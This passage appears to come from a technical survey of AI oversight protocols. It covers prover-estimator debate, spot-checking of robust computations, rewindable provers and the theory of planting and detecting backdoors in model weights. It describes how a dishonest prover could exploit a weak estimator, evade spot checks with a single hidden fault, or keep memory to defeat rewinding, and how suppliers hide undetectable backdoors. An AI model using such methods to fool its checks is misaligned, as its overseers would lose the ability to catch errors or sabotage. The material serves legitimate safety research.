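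Now suppose the prover argues that a contract is sound because each of its 12 clauses is sound. This is an AND of the subclaims, so one wrong answer is enough to change the result. If the errors never coincide, the main claim is wrong with probability 12ε. An AND of *q* true subclaims therefore has ρ = *q*.

Three rounds of splitting into 12 subclaims produce 12³ = 1,728 claims at the bottom. The first reward has weight 1/4³ = 1/64 with the studies and 1/1,728 with the clauses. The smaller this weight, the harder it is for training to separate honest provers from dishonest ones, so it takes something like 64 debates to see the difference with the studies and 1,728 with the clauses. An AND therefore saves nothing over a full check. A challenger who picked subclaims at random would also reach a single flaw once in 1,728 debates.

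The two assumptions are independent. If *N* is prime, an honest prover using the ten intervals from the factoring example could answer every subquestion, since it knows that no interval contains a factor. But the argument is an AND with ρ = 10 at each of about 300 levels, so it is not stable. Conversely, Irving notes in the same comment thread that without 𝒜-provability one could get stability by replacing the problem with a polynomial over a finite field, like the one in Shamir's proof. Each value is then related to many others, so there is always plenty of supporting evidence. But when the problem depends on human judgement, the prover generally can't compute those values.

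### The two bounds in Theorem 6.1

An honest prover always picks the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong and correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. To see what it earns, consider two rounds of splitting with ρ = 4, which gives weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the estimator is wrong by 0.6 on the main claim, by at most 0.1 on the subclaims, and by at most 0.02 on the claims that a person judges.

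The first reward averages (1 − 0.6) × 1/16 = 0.025. Because the argument is stable, the subclaim estimates imply a probability for the main claim that is wrong by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The estimator's earlier figure was wrong by 0.6, so the prover earns at least (0.6 − 0.4) × 1/16 = 0.0125. The same reasoning gives at least (0.1 − 4 × 0.02) × 1/4 = 0.005 in the next round, and the human judgement gives 0.02. These figures add up to 0.0625, or 1/16.

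The total is at least *w* whatever errors the estimator makes. The rewards have to grow so that if the estimator moves its errors down to the subclaims to avoid a penalty now, it is penalized for them later at a rate ρ times higher.

Theorem 6.1 of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* combines a completeness bound of this kind with a soundness bound. Let *V* be the prover's average payoff and *P* the fraction of inputs on which it answers the main question correctly. With the weights used here, the bounds are:

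- Completeness: if the argument is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, some prover in 𝒜 has *V* ≥ *w* against every estimator, however powerful.
- Soundness: for every prover in 𝒜, some estimator of limited size keeps *V* ≤ *wP* + η.

If each assumption holds with probability 1 − γ over the inputs, the completeness bound applies to at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of inputs. The small number η is the total the prover can gain from the estimator's remaining imperfections, and it shrinks as the estimator gets larger.

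The soundness bound holds without either assumption. Even if a dishonest prover splits an easy question into subquestions that nobody can answer, or builds an argument that a tiny error would overturn, it cannot earn more than *wP* + η against a good estimator. If the assumptions fail, the protocol still does not reward wrong answers, but it becomes less useful because honest provers may also earn little. For example, a programmer whose giant function happens to be correct gets the same low estimates as one whose function is full of bugs, unless he can supply tests or other evidence.

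This separation has limits. If a developer makes an argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence and assuming they are independent, soundness also depends on that assumption. The human judgements also have to be right. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagines people who always rate claims with a positive sentiment as probable. A prover could choose subclaims on which human judgements contradict each other, and the estimator would lose whether it disagreed with the judge or was inconsistent. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of evaluating a large argument that people could in principle judge in full, so systematic bias that would spoil the full evaluation can also spoil the debate. He thinks protocols might resist some kinds of bias, but he doesn't claim that this one does.

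Barnes raised a different doubt in the same discussion. She had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, because an overseer can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell an honest argument that is long and delicate from a dishonest one that looks the same. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The theorem does leave this problem open. It shows that an estimator can resist obfuscation without vastly more computing power than the prover, but it helps an honest prover only if a stable argument exists.

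### Reading the result of training from the payoff

The soundness bound also gives the developer a test of whether training worked. Rearranging it gives

*P* ≥ (*V* − η)/*w*.

With *w* = 1/64 and η = 0.001, an average payoff of 0.015 means that the prover answers at least 89.6% of questions correctly. An average payoff of 0.005 guarantees only 25.6%, which is too low to be useful for yes-or-no questions. The developer can calculate these bounds without knowing the right answers or checking either assumption. If the task has no stable argument, or the prover cannot answer its own subquestions, the payoff may stay low, in which case the developer learns that debate has not produced a trustworthy prover for this task.

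The average payoff is informative only if it is estimated accurately. In the worst case, individual payoffs vary by about 1 in either direction, and estimating their average to within 0.001 takes a million debates or more. It takes far fewer if the estimator is almost always right, because most payoffs are then close to zero.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a good estimator, and a prover can also earn a high payoff by exploiting a bad one. If the estimator's payoff is within α of the best possible reply to this prover, the developer must subtract α as well as η. She can check for this problem by freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's payoff falls, the earlier figure was too high. If it doesn't, the training may still have missed a better estimator.

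The bound on *P* is also only an average-case guarantee, so it does not vouch for any single answer.

### What training has to achieve

Theorem 6.2, which describes the outcome of training, uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other (the estimator) then chooses its best reply. The prover must go first because the proof builds the estimator by calling a fixed prover many times. No single estimator strategy works against every prover, so this protocol lacks the dominant honest strategy that makes training more stable in doubly-efficient debate.

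At an exact equilibrium, the prover gets at least what an honest prover would, and the two bounds then push *P* towards 1. Real training only gets close to an equilibrium. Under the conditions that the first preprint gave for its equilibrium theorem, guaranteeing more than 80% correct answers with *w* = 1/64 requires each side's payoff to be within about 0.0004 of the best it could get, and each of the two assumptions to hold on all but about one input in 5,000. The second requirement is so strict because an honest prover gains only 1/64 when the assumptions hold but can lose about 1 when they don't, so a few unstable arguments could make its average payoff negative.

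In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the protocol. They used two copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters as prover and estimator, and larger language models replaced the human judge. The task was to answer reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Guan and Hou report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

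The experiment shows that good equilibrium properties don't guarantee successful training, but it was not a close test of the theorem. Training ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, so the prover had at most 20 updates. The estimator learned to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims, whereas the theory has it minimise the prover's payoff. These goals differ because an estimator can be accurate on most subclaims and still be wrong on the ones the prover chooses. In a comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but results from models this small give little support for that.

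### The size of the estimator

The proof in the first preprint needs an estimator of size proportional to

*q* · 2^(2*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the input and each unit of size may include a call to the prover. The exponential factor comes from storing a probability for each of the 2^*q* possible combinations of answers to the subclaims. The theorem therefore treats *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the problem.

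Reducing the number of subclaims from 12 to six lowers *q* · 2^(2*q*) from about 200 million to about 25,000. Six studies of which four are favourable still have ρ = 4, so a narrower argument greatly reduces the estimator's work without making the rewards smaller. But three rounds of splitting then cover only 216 claims at the bottom instead of 1,728, and the saving over a full check shrinks from a factor of 27 to about 3.4.

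Instability also requires a larger estimator, because η has to be well below *w* for the payoff to be informative. The *w* for the AND of 12 clauses is 27 times smaller than the *w* for the 12 studies, so the estimator must be 27 times more precise, which makes it 27² = 729 times larger.

These figures describe a construction in a proof. A trained model might produce good probabilities without storing anything like 2^*q* numbers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. UK AISI lists removing one of the factors in the bound, or proving it necessary, as an open problem. It also notes in its agenda that the existence proof depends on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects this is unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

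### The correction of July 2026

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* first appeared as a preprint on 16 June 2025 with an incorrect main theorem. The error involved the kind of probability the estimator gives, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

In the first version, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability conditional on the answers the verifier had randomly drawn for the earlier ones. When the prover picked a subclaim, the debate continued with that conditional probability. The definition of stability also used conditional probabilities.

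The factoring example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the random draw puts the factor in the third interval. The estimator has said that only one interval contains a factor, so it must now give a probability of 1 that the seventh interval contains none. But the draw has no effect on where the factor is, and there is still a one in ten chance that it is in the seventh interval. The prover can pick that interval, say 1 is too high, and gain 0.1 on average without knowing anything about the factor. The estimator could avoid this by answering 0.9 whatever the draw. The ten answers would then be independent, and the chance that no interval contains a factor would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. That contradicts the estimator's statement that *N* is certainly composite, and the prover would gain from the contradiction.

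The repaired version uses each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its overall probability without conditioning on the answers to the others. For the seventh interval, this is 0.9 both before and after the draw, so the prover has nothing to exploit. The estimator can still represent the belief that exactly one interval contains a factor, because that belief concerns how the subclaims are related.

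The change also affected which arguments count as stable. The first version's condition, (ε, ρ)-stability, required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank between the subclaims and the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving's example was an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim. Barnes observed that this requirement excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all of its steps to be correct. With marginal probabilities, ρ cannot be less than 1, because all the subclaims might be wrong at the same time. Arguments that accumulate errors are now admissible, but with a smaller *w*.

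The first version's bounds had the same form as the ones above. For *n*-bit inputs, it guaranteed an honest prover at least (1 − ε)/*n* and limited every prover to *P*/*n* + η. Anyone citing the theorem should check which version the citation refers to. UK AISI's agenda page still uses (ε, ρ)-stability and a related condition on independent evidence called s-supportedness. The page lists whether (ε, ρ)-stability is the right definition as an open problem, which the correction has partly answered.

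### Where the assumptions might be weakened

Several other questions on the agenda remain relevant after the correction. For example, the completeness proof requires the honest prover to find the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong, and UK AISI asks whether a less accurate prover would be enough.

The calculation with growing rewards suggests a partial answer. If the prover can only find a subclaim on which the estimator's error is at least half its worst error, the calculation still works when the rewards grow by a factor of 2ρ each round instead of ρ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, *w* falls from 1/64 to 1/512. The developer can therefore assume less about how well the prover judges the estimator, but the training signal becomes one eighth as strong. The developer must still assume 𝒜-provability in full, because the prover has to know the right answers to name the direction of each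 error.

No amount of evidence can stabilise some steps in an argument, and UK AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one such step. For example, a prover who argues that a contract is enforceable may first have to decide which country's law applies. If that decision is wrong, all the evidence that follows is about the wrong law. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, including the estimator, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

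The guarantee can still hold with a single delicate step if everyone knows in advance where it is, because the rewards can grow by a larger factor in that round alone. With two rounds at ρ = 4 and one AND of 12 subclaims, *w* is 1/(4 × 4 × 12) = 1/192, compared with 1/1,728 if all three rounds were ANDs of that size. But this doesn't help if the prover itself gets a step wrong, because an honest mistake about which law applies violates 𝒜-provability.

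UK AISI suggests distinguishing accidental mistakes from strategic ones. It expects accidental mistakes to do less damage, since nobody chose them to have the greatest effect. A protocol that only had to prevent strategic mistakes might then need a weaker form of stability. This idea is closely related to asking for honesty instead of correctness. Nobody has yet turned it into a theorem.

How often real questions have stable arguments is an empirical matter. Barnes suspects that honest debaters in her experiments sometimes lost because they used poor tactics, and that they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thinks that some knowledge, such as translation a model has learned without supervision, has no compact, stable argument behind it. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook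 uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau wrote that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

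## Checking a single model when the task tolerates errors

Debate gets its guarantee from a second model that opposes the first. An overseer with only one model, and no reason to trust it, cannot get the same guarantee for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no protocol lets a single prover convince a much weaker verifier about every computation that uses an oracle. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are independent coin flips. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the verifier only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

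### Why the verifier would have to check everything

Suppose a computation asks ℓ yes-or-no questions of an oracle and outputs the parity of the answers, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any single answer changes the output. Consider any protocol in which an honest prover always succeeds and the verifier asks the oracle at most *q* questions.

A dishonest prover can pick one of the ℓ questions at random and run the honest prover's program, but feed it the opposite of the oracle's true answer to that question. The program then argues for the wrong parity exactly as it would if the oracle had given that answer. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle the same question. Since the answers are random, the conversation doesn't reveal which question that is, so the verifier asks it with probability at most *q*/ℓ. With 200 questions and ten checks,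 the verifier accepts the wrong parity at least 95% of the time. To reduce the soundness error to 1/3, it would have to ask at least two thirds of the questions.

The original proof uses a different computation, which Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* as accepting only if every answer in a list is 0. Checking that every passage of a contract is acceptable has the same form.

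Without a truthful opponent, then, the overseer has to assume something about the task or about the oracle.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues restrict the task to ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the question is whether most of 120 studies support a conclusion, and 80 of them do. It takes 20 wrong answers to remove the majority, so the computation is robust for ε = 19/120, or about 16%. Parity is robust only for ε below 1/ℓ, which allows no wrong answers.

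The prover lists all ℓ questions with their answers and claims an output. If the output is wrong, either it does not follow from the listed answers, or more than a fraction ε of those answers are wrong. Whether the output follows from the list does not depend on the oracle, so the verifier can check this with an algebraic proof in the style of Shamir's. To check the answers, the verifier picks *k* entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that all *k* checks miss is at most (1 − ε)^*k*. With ε = 5%, 59 checks detect the problem at least 95% of the time, even for a million questions, because the number of checks needed does not depend on ℓ.

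The honest prover in these protocols has access to the oracle. In practice, a model would often have to predict the lawyer's answers, because the aim is to spare her the work. The published protocols reject after a single mismatch, so a model whose predictions are 99% accurate would pass 59 checks only about 55% of the time. If the verifier instead made 190 checks and tolerated up to four mismatches, it would have less than a 5% chance of rejecting this model and less than a 5% chance of accepting one with a 5% error rate.

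Spot-checking also requires the prover to finalize its list before learning which entries the verifier will check. The list is too long for the verifier to read, so the prover keeps it and could alter entries later. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols prevents this with a hash tree, a cryptographic method for computing a short fingerprint of a long list. The prover sends the fingerprint first. It can later reveal any entry with a short proof that the entry is in the fingerprinted list, but it cannot substitute a different entry without breaking the hash function.

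Another protocol avoids cryptography by using an interactive proof of proximity. The verifier reads only a few entries in a list of the oracle's answers to the computation's questions, and it rejects with high probability if the list is far from every list that would give the claimed output. If the claimed output is wrong, robustness guarantees that the list of true answers is far from all such lists, so the verifier will probably reject as long as the entries it reads match the true list. To check that they match, the verifier asks the oracle the questions for those entries, and a further proof confirms that the computation would have asked them.

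### When later questions depend on earlier answers

That further proof is straightforward if the input alone determines every question. It is harder if the questions are adaptive, meaning that some depend on the answers to others. Suppose the first question about a contract is whether French law governs it, and the answer decides whether the next 199 questions are about French or English law. A prover could lie about the first and answer the rest truthfully, and the verifier would confirm those 199 answers even though the questions were about the wrong country's law.

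This computation is not robust, because one wrong answer at the start can change the output. Chen and colleagues account for this in their definition by comparing each answer with the true answer to the question actually asked, given the earlier answers. Their method therefore requires that no small set of early answers can decide the result.

Even for robust computations, the verifier must check that the sampled questions were the right ones, which depends on earlier answers it has not seen. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into *d* levels, where each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The protocol starts with the final output and works down, and at each level the prover shows that the questions the verifier sampled follow from the lower-level answers. The questions at level 1 depend only on the input, so an ordinary proof is enough to check them.

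This recursion alone is not enough, because each step shows only that the sampled questions follow from some list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could switch between them after learning what the verifier will read.

To close the gap, the prover first sends a checksum of its list for each level. A checksum is a short string computed from the list so that two different lists never share one if both are close to the true list. At most one nearby list can then match the checksum, so the prover cannot switch lists. The matching list may still contain some errors, but robustness ensures that they don't change the output. The checksums must be longer when the protocol tolerates more errors, so the amount the verifier receives grows with ε times ℓ.

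### Assumptions about the oracle

The task need not be robust if the oracle *O* is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field and the verifier can query it at any point in the field. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover commits to a polynomial *G*, where *G*(*i*) is the *i*th question, and a polynomial *F*, where *F*(*i*) is the answer. The prover shows that the claimed output follows from these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point *u* and uses one query to check that *F*(*u*) = *O*(*G*(*u*)).

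One query is enough because a single wrong answer makes *F* a different polynomial from *O*(*G*), and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. For a computation with a million steps and an oracle of degree 100, the two polynomials agree at no more than 100 million points, out of at least 2^128 in a typical field. This method would catch a single wrong answer even in a parity computation.

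Human judgement generally has no such structure. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but evaluating the polynomial at a random point generally requires computing with every entry. The verifier can avoid this work only if a trusted party does it instead. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

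They give the following verifier costs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The input length is *n*, the longest chain of steps in the computation has length *D*, and the soundness error is 2^−σ where σ appears.

| Setting | Provers covered | Oracle questions | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust task, no adaptive questions | All | σ/ε | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *D* |
| Robust task, *d* levels of questions | All | σ*d*/ε | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *dD* |
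| Robust task, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1 | *n* | log *n* |

For a fixed ε, the term εℓ*D* grows with the number of questions, so the protocols without cryptography save more on human answers than on computing time. The verifier can reduce this term by using a smaller ε than the task allows, but must then ask more questions.

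Chiesa and colleagues instead rely on the oracle, the party that answers the questions. Their protocol is mainly meant for verifying results computed from confidential data, but it could also be used for oversight. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The prover then shows that it has a signed answer to every question and that the output follows from those answers. This works for any computation, including a parity, assuming that a standard type of hash function is secure and that the oracle keeps its key secret and signs only genuine answers.

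However, the signer has to answer every question. The lawyer would need to read and sign off on all 200 passages, so the protocol would save work for a client who wants to check the result, but not for her. With spot-checking, the model can fill its list with predictions, and she judges only the passages in the sample.

### Restoring the model to a saved state

Guan and colleagues make the prover keep to one list by using a rewindable interactive proof, in which the verifier can save the prover's state and restore it at any time. The protocol for a robust computation works as follows.

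1. The prover carries out the computation, records every step and oracle answer, and encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places. It keeps the encoded record, and the verifier saves the prover's state.
2. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the encoded record to check that it is close to a valid record with the claimed output. Before each request, it restores the saved state.
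3. The verifier picks some oracle questions at random, recovers the questions and recorded answers with the prover's help, and asks the oracle whether the answers are right.

If its state were not restored, a prover that had already revealed symbol 7 could choose symbol 12 to fit it. A restored prover has no trace of the first request, so its replies are the same as if it had written out the whole record in advance. It also resembles a second prover that cannot communicate with the first. Guan and colleagues show that a single rewindable prover can prove to a verifier anything that several isolated provers can, with the same soundness error.

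Because the verifier can restore the prover's state, the protocol needs no hash tree or checksums, but it still needs robustness. In the parity argument, the dishonest prover could store its one altered answer in the saved state, and the restored copies would all give answers consistent with the same wrong output. Restoring the state does make verification more efficient. After a one-time step in which the verifier processes a description of the computation, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and barely on the length of the computation. It needs about 1/ε oracle questions for a fixed soundness error.

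In exchange, the overseer must assume that the model has no memory outside the restored state. This is plausible for a model that runs on the overseer's own machine without network access, but an agent that can write files, send messages or leave data with another program could keep notes between requests. The snapshot must also include any random numbers the model uses. The oracle could also serve as memory if the model can consult it directly. The theory treats the oracle as a fixed function, but a human oracle, such as a lawyer, remembers what the model asked and might reveal it in later replies.

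### An experiment with up to 67 million oracle questions

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol uses with an image classifier of the kind used as the judge in the original debate experiment. The classifier predicts a handwritten digit from a view of six pixels. The oracle takes a view and a candidate digit, and returns whether the classifier picks that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs whether the classifier picks the candidate for most of them.

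The experiments used 50 images and between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle gates, the points where the computation calls the oracle. The soundness error was 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The table gives medians for some sizes.

| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle questions | Time to evaluate directly | Verifier's time relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
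| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2^16 (about 66,000) | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46.2× | 117× |
| 2^22 (about 4.2 million) | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2^24 (about 16.8 million) | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The number of questions stayed close to 76 because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million gates. This comparison understates the protocol's advantage, since each oracle question was only a lookup in a table of the classifier's precomputed answers. If every question required a person or a large model, the verifier would become faster at a much smaller number of gates.

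The experiment provides less evidence about whether the method would work for realistic oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images whose smallest computation had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results do not show how common robustness is. They assumed that saving and restoring the state takes no time, although copying a real model's state does. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. A prover is needed only when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

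In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle, with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the speedup came from using a lower security level, which is acceptable because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, in front of the verifier. A prover attacking Flock can retry offline until it finds a proof that passes.

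### Robustness and stability

Robustness resembles ρ-stability, a condition that prover-estimator debate requires and that limits how much errors in subclaims can affect the claim they support. But the two conditions cover different errors and have different consequences when they fail.

| | ε-robustness | ρ-stability |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The final output of the whole computation | Each claim, against errors in its immediate subclaims |
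| Errors it covers | Any set of wrong answers up to a fraction ε of the total | Random errors, however they are related, with a limit on each subclaim's chance of being wrong |
| If it fails | The verifier may accept a wrong output | An honest prover may earn too little |

For a single split, robustness is the stronger condition. If each answer is wrong with probability at most *p*, the average fraction of wrong answers is at most *p*, so the chance that the fraction exceeds ε is at most *p*/ε. An ε-robust argument is therefore ρ-stable with ρ at most 1/ε. But a stable argument need not be robust. Suppose a computation receives answers to 200 questions, but its output depends only on the first answer. The output is wrong exactly as often as that answer, so ρ = 1, the best possible value. Yet changing that one answer, 0.5% of the total, changes the output.

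The difference grows over several rounds of splitting. Suppose each of three rounds splits every claim into 12, like the caffeine studies, and two errors are again enough to remove the majority. Eight well-placed errors among the 1,728 claims at the bottom can then overturn the main claim. Random spot checks would have to cover about 540 of those claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. Prover-estimator debate needs only one human judgement per debate for the same argument, although its training signal is weak.

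An unstable argument can show up as a low payoff for the prover, but a spot-checking verifier gets no such warning when a task is not robust. It still accepts every honest prover, because completeness does not depend on robustness, but it may also accept a dishonest prover's wrong output. An overseer who relies on spot-checking therefore needs evidence that the task is robust before she starts.

### The contract with one fatal clause

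The contract check fails this requirement when one clause out of 200 is ruinous. A verifier that assumed ε = 5% and made 59 checks would miss the clause about 70% of the time.

The requirement is slightly weaker than it first appears. Guan and colleagues define robustness for one input at a time, and it matters only for inputs on which the prover's claim is false. A sound draft is also fragile, since a single wrong answer would make it look faulty, but a prover that calls it sound is telling the truth, so there is no false claim to detect. When the claim is that a draft is sound, the protocol therefore requires every bad draft to have faults in more than a fraction ε of its passages. The lawyer's original random sample relied on the same assumption, so the more elaborate protocol has not weakened it.

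Because the model also writes the draft, robustness in this setting is partly an assumption about the model's behaviour. A firm could study old contracts and find that bad ones usually have many faults, but a model trained against spot checks would get more reward for drafts with a single hidden fault than for drafts with many.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural when the oracle represents human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that changes with a few of their answers is not very meaningful. This argument has some force. If the lawyer misjudges 1% of passages at random, she has only a 13% chance of judging every passage correctly in a sound 200-passage draft. But although this shows that fragile tasks are hard to judge, it doesn't show that they are rare. A single clause can ruin a contract even if the people checking it are unreliable.

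They also suggest using redundancy to make tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Five readers per passage would give 1,000 answers, and three wrong answers about one passage could still hide the fatal clause. The check would withstand random mistakes better, but a dishonest prover would need to falsify only 0.3% of the answers instead of 0.5%.

Other tasks have the same difficulty. Guan and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single email can prove a violation, so one wrong answer might be enough to produce a false report that the company broke no law.

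Tasks that involve weighing a lot of evidence are better candidates, unless the evidence is evenly balanced. But when the result is a simple majority, the verifier may not need a prover. The protocols are most useful for long computations in which early answers determine later questions, and these computations may be the hardest to make robust. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet the condition.

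Chen and colleagues also assume that the verifier already has a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. They list the case where nobody has such a description as another open problem. A law firm could write one for checking 200 separate passages, but would struggle to write one for judging whether a negotiation strategy is wise.

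## What must hold before hidden behaviour can be found in a model's weights

An overseer with a copy of the weights has a complete description of what the model does on every input. She can run the model as often as she likes, read every intermediate value and retrain it. Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed, finite network, so the obstacle to finding hidden behaviour is computing time.

Suppose the law firm buys its drafting model from a supplier who has planted a backdoor that makes the model write a ruinous clause whenever a client's email contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is rare, tests will miss the backdoor. Whether the firm can find it in the weights depends on how the supplier hid it and on what the firm can assume about the model or the task.

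### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier. With a secret key, the supplier can later change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifier from one produced by honest training. The paper proves two main results, for different levels of access.

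- Black-box access: if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), a supplier can backdoor the output of any training procedure so that no efficient tester who only queries the model can detect it.
- White-box access: if certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case, a supplier can backdoor a classifier trained by a method called random Fourier features so that no efficient tester can detect it, even with all the weights and the training data.

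Someone who can read the weights may be able to detect the first kind of backdoor, because the theorem does not rule this out. But she cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ, so she might learn that a backdoor exists without learning what triggers it. Reading the weights does not help her against the second kind.

In the white-box result, the supplier runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. A proof that the supplier ran the right program would therefore not protect the customer unless the customer also supplied or checked those numbers.

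The white-box theorem covers only random Fourier features and, under a different hardness assumption, random networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights in these networks come from a known random distribution, and that the proof does not have to deal with signals passing through several layers. By contrast, developers usually adjust all the layers of a network through many small training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

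Both theorems also depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions, so a sufficiently good algorithm could in principle defeat the backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies statistical undetectability, a stronger notion that would hold even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A firm that can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when a client sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

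1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution 𝒟 of inputs and a clean function *f* from a class ℱ.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from 𝒟.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from ℱ. It must give the wrong answer at *x*\* and differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from 𝒟.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

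The class ℱ is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for blind guessing.

The game's main assumption is that the attacker does not choose the trigger. Suppose ℱ contains the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew *x*\* from the start could choose a clean function that outputs 1 only at *x*\* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only at another random point. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single point, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has chosen *f* prevents this.

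Rarity hides a trigger from sampling tests, but in this game it helps the defender, because a smaller ε limits how much the attacker can change. How small ε must be depends on the flexibility of the class, measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

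max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(ℱ) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Reliable defence is possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(ℱ).

The defender in the proof uses the suspect function only to label inputs. It labels a random sample, learns a new function from those labels, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer, the defender reports a trigger. Each sample must be large enough to learn from, yet small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses the game at most about 0.15% of the time. If ε were one in a thousand instead, each sample would have only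 200 inputs and the bound would guarantee nothing.

If the class contains every pattern of answers on 100 equally likely inputs, changing one answer produces another function that looks just as normal as the first. For ordinary neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights, so with a billion weights the theorem would apply only to backdoors that affect far less than one input in a billion.

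### When the defender must be efficient

The learning algorithm in that proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a function that is probably close to the true one. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can run that algorithm.

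General programs, modelled as the class of all polynomial-size circuits, are not efficiently defendable if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was the original. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions. The result holds even when *f* and *f*\* differ on one input out of 2^*n*, where a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win. An efficient defender given the whole circuit and the trigger does barely better than chance.

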